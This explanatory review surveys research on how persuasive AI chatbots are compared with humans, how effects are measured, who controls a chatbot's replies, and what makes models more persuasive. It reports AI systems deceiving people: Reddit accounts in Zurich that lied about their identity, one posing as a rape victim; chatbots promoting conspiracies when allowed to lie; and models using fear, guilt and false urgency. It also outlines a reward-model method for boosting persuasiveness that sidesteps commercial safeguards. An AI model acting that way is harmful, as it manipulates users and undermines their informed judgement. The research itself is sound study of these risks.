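# How persuasive AI systems are, and which users are most exposed to systems they do not control

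## What persuasion is, how it is measured, and who sets what a chatbot says

AI persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe, prefer or do. Research now centres on chatbots, which run on large language models. These programs learn to predict text by training on huge collections of writing, and can then converse on almost any subject. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design.

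Psychologists have run experiments on persuasion since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with speeches, articles and advertisements that anyone could see and answer. Few people other than the user see a chatbot's reply, yet one company can change the replies all its users receive, sometimes within a day. So it matters whether chatbots are more persuasive than people, and which users are most open to influence from a system someone else controls.

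One or two companies may set what a chatbot says. The *owner* trains the model and decides how it behaves by default. The *operator* deploys the model in a product and writes its standing instructions. The operator is often the owner, but it may be another firm, such as a bank that uses the model on its help page. The *user* talks to the system and usually cannot see or change the operator's instructions.

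### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, without force. It need not be deliberate. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion because a system can change beliefs that its designers never meant to change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, he decided that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of that.

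Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, so that they cannot weigh the reasons. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and contrasts it with "rational persuasion". This difference is one of vocabulary, and the harder disagreement is over which acts count as manipulation.

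The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) compares rival accounts of what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which a person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a chatbot with secret instructions very well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since people call both manipulative and neither hides anything. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, but a teenager who nags for a phone has tricked nobody. Defining manipulation as a form of pressure includes nagging but excludes quiet deceit. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers most cases but doesn't explain why both are called manipulation. Shlomo Cohen does without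 a strict definition and treats the difference between manipulation and ordinary influence as a matter of degree.

The dispute has practical consequences for chatbots. Suppose an operator instructs a chatbot to recommend a certain tax whenever the economy comes up, using only true statements. If manipulation is hidden influence, this is manipulation, because the user does not know about the instruction. If manipulation is trickery, this is manipulation only if the one-sided selection of true statements leaves the user with a false picture. Most people would call the same statements persuasion if they came from a chatbot that carries a campaign's logo. Researchers call persuasion *overt* when the chatbot argues openly for a position and *covert* when it inserts arguments or promotion into a conversation without saying so.

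A further difficulty is that many philosophical definitions require a manipulator who means to manipulate. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether "manipulation" can apply to a system's output when no human intended the influence. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, does not require an intent to manipulate. On his account, someone manipulates by influencing people with no regard for whether the method shows them real reasons. A company that trains a chatbot to please its users, and never checks how this affects their beliefs, might meet that standard without wanting to mislead anyone.

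Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative tactics in the model's replies, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, and separately recorded whether people changed their minds. In conversations about public policy, a model explicitly instructed to use these tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies, while a model given only a covert goal did so in 8.8%. Both changed people's minds more than written information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. At least on that subject, then, the number of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how much people change their minds. Nor does a large effect establish whether the influence was fair, and most experiments in this field measure persuasion in the broad sense without assessing its fairness.

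### The standard experiment

The basic design is simple, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a typical version of it:

1. A participant reads a policy proposal and marks agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns the participant at random to a persuader or to a control group.
3. The participant has a text conversation. With a persuader, the median conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. People in the control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic.
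4. The participant marks agreement again.
5. The researchers compare the average final rating in the persuaded group with that in the control group, adjusting for where people started.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. A control group is needed because people often answer the same question differently the second time, even when nobody has argued with them. Subtracting the control group's change removes that drift. It does not correct for another problem, which is that people who have just spent 14 minutes with a persuader may guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want.

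The choice of control also changes what the result means. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one side, so their comparison shows how much more a conversation persuades people than written arguments do. A comparison with small talk measures something different, so the two results are not directly comparable.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two groups rate a plan for free bus travel, and both start at an average of 40. After the conversations the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 42. The effect is

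(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

A *percentage point* (pp) here means one point on the 0 to 100 scale. Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If ratings of the bus plan have a standard deviation of 25 points, the ten-point effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD. If people had disagreed less and the standard deviation were 20, the same effect would be 0.5 SD. Converting to standard deviations makes results from different scales comparable, but the converted effect depends on who took part.

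Percentage points can also mislead, because some studies use them for the share of people who support something rather than for average agreement on a 0-to-100 scale. A ten-point rise in average agreement could turn many opponents of free buses into supporters if most of them started at 45, but would turn almost none if they started at 20. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report one result in several units. A single overt conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, which is 0.49 points on their five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After the same conversations, the share of people on the side the chatbot had argued for rose by 21 percentage points on one of the three questions behind the scale.

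### Assignment and contact

In a paid survey, nearly everyone assigned a persuasive chatbot hears its argument. In ordinary use, a chatbot may be instructed to argue for something but never get a chance to. Researchers then need both the average effect on everyone who used the chatbot and the average effect on those who heard its argument.

The effect of *assignment* (the intent-to-treat effect) is the average over everyone who received the persuasive version, including those who never encountered an argument. The effect of *contact* (the complier average causal effect) is the average among people who encountered the arguments because they received that version. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot instructed to promote free buses. Half of them mention transport, encounter the arguments and shift their views by 4 points, while the other half talk about recipes and don't change their views.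 The effect of assignment is 2 points. Dividing it by the share who encountered the arguments gives the effect of contact, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points.

Velez and colleagues estimated the effect of contact with a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks. Assignment to the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD and raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effect of contact of about 0.068 SD, with an uncertainty range from roughly zero to twice that figure.

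Simply comparing people who met the arguments with those who did not could mislead, because users choose what to ask about. People who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may differ in many ways from people who ask about recipes, and their views on basic income might have drifted apart anyway. The division avoids this problem, but only if the covert instruction affected views solely through conversations containing the arguments and caused nobody to have fewer of those conversations.

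An owner who wants to know how changing a chatbot's instructions would affect public opinion needs the effect of assignment, while a user who has just encountered the argument should care about the effect of contact.

### The layers behind a reply

Ghosh and colleagues trace a chatbot's character to a series of design decisions, from the choice of training data to what appears on the screen. Users cannot see most of these decisions. Six layers matter for persuasion.

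**Training data.** The owner chooses the text the model learns from. Users can rarely inspect this text and cannot change it. A model's political leanings come partly from this text. Most larger models lean slightly left on average, according to research reviewed by Ghosh and colleagues, though the same model may be further right on immigration and further left on reproductive rights.

**Post-training** is the further training an owner gives a model, once it can predict text, to shape how it behaves. Users cannot alter this either, but some owners publish what they are aiming at. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training its Claude models, asks them by default not to share their own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 and presented in *An updated Model Spec for more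 capable and beneficial AI*. Such documents state what the company intends, but a model may not behave as intended, and Anthropic acknowledges this about Claude.

A **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The operator writes it, and users normally do not see it. The operator can rewrite it far faster than anyone can retrain a model, and users of the chatbot Grok saw its replies change abruptly in 2025. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic, which publishes system prompts for its own products, with labs that keep theirs private.

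An operator's instructions also outrank the user's. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the October revision, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. So a user who asks for a neutral answer may not get one if a permitted higher-level instruction conflicts with that request.

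**Search and retrieval.** Many products fetch web pages or company files and add them to what the model reads. The operator chooses the search tool and the sources. Outsiders can also influence what the model reads by writing web pages that they hope chatbots will pick up, and Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about political uses of this practice. Users can often see which pages a reply cites, but not which ones it left out.

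**Memory.** Some products store notes about a user and feed them into later conversations. The operator decides what the system keeps, but users can often read the notes, delete them or switch the feature off. This information can also be moved between companies. For example, Velez and colleagues asked participants who were already chatbot users to provide a document in which their chatbot described their preferences.

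**The user's message.** Users fully control this layer, but it can affect the chatbot's answers in ways they do not expect. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin when they were asked in Russian but answered them in English. Operators can also influence what users ask. Velez and colleagues put suggested conversation topics about the economy on their chatbot's home page to create openings for its arguments.

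How many of these layers a person can reach depends on the kind of access they have. Details differ between products and change often, but the usual pattern is this:

| | System prompt | Search and memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | Cannot edit it; can often add personal preferences | Can often switch features off and delete memories | Cannot change it |
| Paying user | As for a free user | As for a free user, often with more features | Cannot change it, but can often choose among more models |
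| Developer with programming access | Writes it, within the owner's rules | Chooses the sources and designs the memory | Can sometimes add a round of training through the owner's service |
| Person running an open-weight model | Writes it freely | Controls both | Can retrain the model, given skill and hardware |

Paying gives users little extra control over a chatbot. They mostly get more use and a wider choice of models, and sometimes no advertising. Developers get much more control through programming access, which lets their software send text directly to the model and makes them operators.

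An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download. A person who runs a copy at home is not subject to an operator's decisions, and nobody else can change the model overnight. But the leanings from training are stored in the parameters, so the download includes them. A system prompt that asks for balance may hide these leanings for a while, but its effect may wear off. Ghosh and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found models drifting from their assigned character within about eight exchanges. Retraining can shift a leaning, but the person has to notice it first.

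### Exposure

A user's *exposure* is how open they are to influence from a system they do not control. It has three parts: how often they encounter persuasive content, how much it sways them, and what they can do about it.

The distinction between how often people receive a message and how far it moves them comes from political science. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, start from the point that a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. They judged that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because persuasive conversations were hard to deliver at scale, but they expected the risk to grow with use. Simon also thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once you have it. Reach can matter more than the size of the effect. A conversation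 that moves people 10 points but reaches one user in a hundred shifts the average by 0.1 points, while a remark that moves people 1 point and reaches half of all users shifts it by 0.5 points.

What a person can do about a chatbot's slant depends on their access, as shown in the table, and on their knowledge and circumstances. Someone who suspects a slant can check the claim elsewhere, change a setting or switch to another chatbot. An employee has fewer options if their company permits only one chatbot and they have never seen its system prompt.

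## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

An experiment with only a chatbot and a control group can't show whether a person would have been just as persuasive. To find out, researchers need human persuaders who argue for the same position under the same conditions. The result then depends heavily on which people they choose and how motivated those people are to win.

### Earlier comparisons

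In 2025 the evidence still suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with human communicators, selected from 112 records found in five databases. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded twelve comparisons. The average difference, with more weight given to the more precise results, was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an uncertainty range from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that average is half a point.

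The results behind this average varied far more than chance would explain. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old at the time, and in seven of the twelve, people read a single message and could not reply. Hölbling and colleagues used one statistical analysis to try to separate the effects of model, format and topic. It ranked live conversation well above single messages, but it also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated five effects from only twelve data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn against relying on it.

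Human persuaders in this kind of research often have little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, addressed this by paying both persuaders and quiz takers. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question and a reward for choosing correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

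Quiz takers followed Claude on 67.5% of questions and paid human persuaders on 59.9%. People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human when the persuader argued for the right answer, and fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human when the persuader argued for a wrong one.

Claude's lead shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had once seen through Claude's misleading advice, staying at least 80% confident in the right answer, followed it less from then on, while seeing through a human's had no such effect. In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 misled people more often than humans had, but it had no significant lead overall. This comparison is weaker because Liu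 and colleagues reused the human results from the first experiment.

### The contest with experts

The quiz persuaders had money at stake but no particular skill. Hackenburg and colleagues sought the best human persuaders they could find for four experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations as the targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered each experiment, publicly filing their plans before collecting the data.

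Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. Each proposal included a drawback, so that nobody could agree to it without accepting a downside. One was to keep the monarchy, even though taxpayers pay for it and nobody elects the head of state. The researchers measured each person's attitude as the average of three answers on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to persuade with information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. The human persuaders logged in at set hours, and the software matched them live with participants, who did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine.

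| Human persuaders | Who they were and how they prepared | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, not chosen for skill | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, which was also their practice | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, who each held about five practice conversations first | 4.6 pp |
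| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who got the issues seven days ahead | 5.9 pp |

The canvassers earned £140 an hour and, like the tournament winners, competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The people they were trying to persuade earned about £12 an hour.

A small number of experts held a large number of conversations, and this creates a statistical trap. Suppose three of the 19 canvassers were brilliant. A naive analysis would count every one of their conversations as separate evidence that canvassers in general are brilliant. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by estimating each final attitude as a sum:

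final attitude = starting attitude + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + this persuader + this participant

The last two terms absorb the peculiarities of individuals, and the leads in the table come from the third.

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points relative to the control group. AI moved them 5.9 points further, for a total of 12.8, so the canvassers had a little over half of AI's effect. AI led laypeople who had won an online tournament by almost the same margin, so the canvassers' thousands of conversations gave them no visible advantage over that group. Skill at persuading people on their doorsteps may not carry over to online chat.

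The evidence doesn't support several more mundane explanations for AI's lead. In the first two experiments, people with a human partner dropped out slightly more often than people with an AI partner, which could bias the comparison, but AI stayed ahead when the researchers recalculated the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. Participants also waited longer for a human partner, but the wait did not account for the gap. The human persuaders showed no sign of tiring over a run of conversations.

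### Coaching the humans, slowing the AI

The debaters had practised before the first experiment, but nobody had told them how persuasive they were, so feedback might have helped. For the second experiment, the researchers built a coaching tool that let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at key moments in their conversations. After this coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 4.6 before.

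The other attempt worked on the AI. In the first experiment the debaters had written messages of about 51 words and taken about 92 seconds over each, so the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to the same pace. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models obeyed length limits only loosely, some running over and others under. The researchers therefore corrected the length day by day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the instruction for the next day was to write messages of

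(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*) words.

If half the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 61 words, the target for the next day is (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words. If the model averages 41 words for the rest of the experiment, its overall average will be 51.

The coached debaters were as persuasive as this slower, terser AI. Because the software assigned participants at random, the limits must have eliminated the AI's lead. But the limits changed several things at once. A short message holds fewer facts, answers to objections and polite phrases, and a slow one may seem more thoughtful or more tedious.

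### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead comes mainly from the amount of information. They measured this by counting *fact-checkable claims*, statements that could be checked against evidence, whether or not they are true. Software picked the claims out of every persuader's messages and searched the web to verify them. An unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

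Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for close to 90% of the variation in average attitude change. The same pattern held among the humans alone and among the AI systems alone. Most of the gap between AI and humans disappeared when the researchers held the number of claims constant. On this account, a chatbot persuades for much the same reason as a well-briefed person, but it can produce the information instantly.

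Participants' ratings of their partners fit this too. The limits on speed and length took about 12 points each off ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and participants found the slower AI more human.

An earlier study led by Hackenburg found similar evidence. According to the technology news site The Decoder, each additional factual statement was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density explained 44% of the differences in how convincing the models were. At that rate, dropping from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the drop seems to have been about 4. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants, but it suggests diminishing returns from adding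 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' graph also reflects this pattern, using a logarithmic scale on which going from 10 claims to 20 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40.

A near-perfect correlation between group averages is easier to get than it sounds.

 

The correlation is based on a small number of group averages, and any other variable that rises with the number of claims across groups would fit nearly as well. Longer messages and faster replies both contain more claims, so holding the number of claims constant also holds much of the length and speed constant.

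The fit was also weaker when Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims. This counts somewhat against the idea that people were learning facts and updating their views. Someone in a 14-minute chat can rarely check a statistic, so an invented figure may persuade them about as well as a real one. People may be responding to the impression that their chat partner is well informed.

Liu and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on their quiz. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat to the humans' 14, but when Liu and colleagues analyzed several language features together, length no longer clearly predicted whether people complied, while words of total certainty such as "absolutely" and "definitely" did. However, DeepSeek used such words more than Claude and persuaded less, which doesn't fit this explanation.

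Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the information prompt that had done best in Hackenburg's earlier study. In their first experiment, the prompt made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the share of people who took its side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. This counts against the rule that more facts always persuade more, though a model told to use facts may not make more factual claims.

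A cleaner test would fix the length and speed of the messages and vary only the number of claims. Outsiders can do only limited analysis of the existing conversations because the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, prohibits sharing the transcripts. They often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train more persuasive models. The researchers published 24 examples and the measures computed from the rest. The volume of information is the best-supported explanation of AI's lead so far, but nobody has separated its effect from those of fluency and confidence.

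### Real money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant chose to give to the charity Save the Children. They measured donations because people can agree with a proposal on a slider without giving anything up. Earlier research had also found that a conversation's effect on attitudes may be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and that fact-heavy conversations were worse at getting people to take political action.

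The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus (about 21p), and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more (about 7p).

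Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven ways the researchers thought a conversation might lead to a donation, such as stirring emotion and helping people plan to give. The AI had instructions to use only one of them. It may have used all seven, but people who are impressed by a conversation partner also tend to rate that partner higher on everything, and ratings collected afterwards cannot distinguish between these explanations.

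Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the result is weak evidence about real giving because the sums were fractions of a pound. The firm's record works out at about £36 per donor of the donor's own money, whereas the participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received. The experiment does establish that AI's advantage extends beyond people's stated opinions, but it is still unknown how AI would fare when people have to give their own money.

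### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Among people from the first two experiments, a median of 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially. People from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after a median of 4.5 months, and this time the researchers detected no effect on how much they gave.

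The researchers measured the effect only twice, so they could not tell how it faded in between. If it shrank by the same proportion each month, it would have halved about every three and a half months. It could equally have dropped steeply in the first two weeks and then levelled off, in which case the small remaining effect might last. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey invitation months later may differ from those who ignore it.

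Some effects may be more durable. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The two findings do not conflict, because two months is much shorter than ten and a specific false belief is a different target from a general view on pensions or protest.

In an election, the timing of a conversation matters more than its average effect, because persuasion in the final week only has to last a few days. A campaign that wanted to change people's views for years would have to keep talking to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research test repeated conversations.

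### How far the result reaches

The claim that AI out-persuades expert humans holds for typed conversations between strangers, and typing is much slower than speech. A message of 51 words every 92 seconds is about 33 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. If AI is more persuasive because it delivers information faster, a canvasser who could speak would close much of the gap, while an AI that spoke would have to slow down to a pace its listener could follow.

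The experiment also took away other things canvassers normally use, such as a face, a voice and a uniform. How much these help is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues point to large studies in which video persuaded only slightly better than text and sympathetic listening over video added nothing. They also note that someone the listener already trusts, such as a friend or a doctor, might persuade better than any of the strangers they recruited. There is little evidence on how well AI persuades by voice. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes an experiment in which 24 people talked with an AI by voice and changed their views more than a control group did, but the experiment did not compare the AI with human persuaders.

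Even in text, some of the chat window's rules limited the humans. They could not start typing while their partner was writing. They also could not paste text, which kept AI-written text out of their messages but prevented them from sending paragraphs written in advance, which a real campaigner would have ready.

Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, which could have made the AI either more or less persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind, and it persuaded them more. On that evidence, a chatbot could be more persuasive when people know it is one. However, the topics were mild, such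 as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

All the participants in the contest with experts lived in Britain. Chatbots have also persuaded people elsewhere. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of roughly 10 points among Canadians and Poles before their 2025 elections, when a chatbot argued for the candidate they liked less, but those experiments had no human persuaders. The closest thing to a comparison in another country is an American study by Chen and colleagues. It found that a conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted at most a minute, though, so people also spent more time with the AI.

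Getting people to spend the time is the harder limit. The researchers paid participants for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and a campaign would need another way to keep people talking that long. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

 The arguments themselves cost almost nothing to produce, so most of that money must go on getting people into the conversation.

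Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency can now get these models, yet there is no evidence of their superhuman persuasion in the real world. Linch is nearly as sceptical and places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. But he also describes a counterexample, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have done better than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The case supports the laboratory result, but people on that forum have already agreed to listen, so it does not show that AI can help campaigns get people's attention, which they struggle to do.

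### Whether persuaded people are better informed

If AI persuades better than people do by supplying more information, the people it persuades might also come away knowing more, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise. That depends on the information being accurate. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. It also depends on what the conversation replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a chatbot that is right most of the time could be more informative than a leaflet but less informative than a good newspaper.

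People's sense of having learned something from an AI is a poor guide to whether it has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI could shift belief substantially in both directions. Participants whose AI promoted the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards, than those whose AI debunked it.

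Debunking did produce more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of the misleading conversations. The instructions made the biggest difference. When Costello and colleagues told the model to provide only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them in the first place. The owner or the operator controls both safeguards, and a user in the middle of a conversation cannot directly tell whether either is in place.

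## What makes a model more persuasive, and who can build one

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the earlier study that found information to be the most persuasive approach. It compares the effects of a model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user on persuasion.

Between December 2024 and May 2025 the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. The experiments followed the standard design and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some of the effects are below one point on the 0 to 100 scale, and a smaller study would probably have missed them.

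AI was more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained after one month. In the contest with experts, about 15% remained after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that much of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly.

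| What differs | Change in persuasive effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.6 pp | The owner |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | The owner |
| A second model picks the most persuasive replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 pp, from 7.3 | Anyone with the data and skill |
| A second model picks the most persuasive replies (companies' finished models) | +0.6 pp, from 9.8 | The owner, or a developer with programming access |
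| Training on successful conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3 pp, which could be chance | Anyone with the data and skill |
| Instructions to use information | +2.3 pp, from 8.3 | Whoever writes the system prompt |
| Personal details about the user | +0.4 pp, from 8.5 | Whoever holds the details |

### Size and the owner's training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation in its initial training. Across all the models, moving from an amount *C*₁ to a larger amount *C*₂ went with a gain of about

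1.59 × log₁₀(*C*₂ ÷ *C*₁) percentage points.

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, so doubling it adds about half a point and multiplying it by a hundred adds 3.2 points.

Companies finish their models in different and mostly secret ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore gave open-weight models of many sizes the same basic training in conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect. Among models that companies had finished themselves, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger.

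The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the best evidence that training can matter more than size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers assume that the versions differ only in their post-training, which outsiders cannot check. If they are right, OpenAI's changes increased persuasiveness by more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, since training it to give fuller answers might have the same effect. Whatever the cause, an operator running a persuasive chatbot on the older version could have gained those points by switching to the newer one.

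### How post-training for persuasion works

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their more successful method relies on a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be:

1. People rate an issue, talk with an AI persuader and rate the issue again. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations.
2. The reward model learns from them to predict, at any point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion will move.
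3. In a new conversation, the persuader drafts at least 12 versions of its next reply.
4. The reward model scores the drafts, and the software sends the one with the highest score.
5. The user answers, and the software repeats steps 3 and 4.

The persuader's own parameters stay the same throughout, so the whole gain comes from selection. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve, selection improves the average reply by roughly

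*r* × *s* × *m*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' persuasiveness, *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the drafts' real persuasiveness, and *m* is how many standard deviations the top score usually lies above the average. For 12 drafts *m* is about 1.63, and for 20 drafts about 1.87, so adding more drafts helps little. If the drafts are nearly identical, *s* is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can't help much.

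Using a reward model to choose among replies added 2.3 points to two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, but only 0.6 points on average to models that companies had finished training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because the finished models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The other method was to train the Llama models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which had no clear benefit. One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the listener is easy to persuade, and a model learns little from copying those.

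Imitation worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on persuasive arguments that Anthropic had released, and tested texts from several sources on 835 Americans. The model's texts changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more after this training than before it. But the model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so part of the gain may be recovery from that. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other research, and the team had not preregistered the study.

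### Whether it takes a leading laboratory

One of the Llama models in the levers study also had 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. With the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

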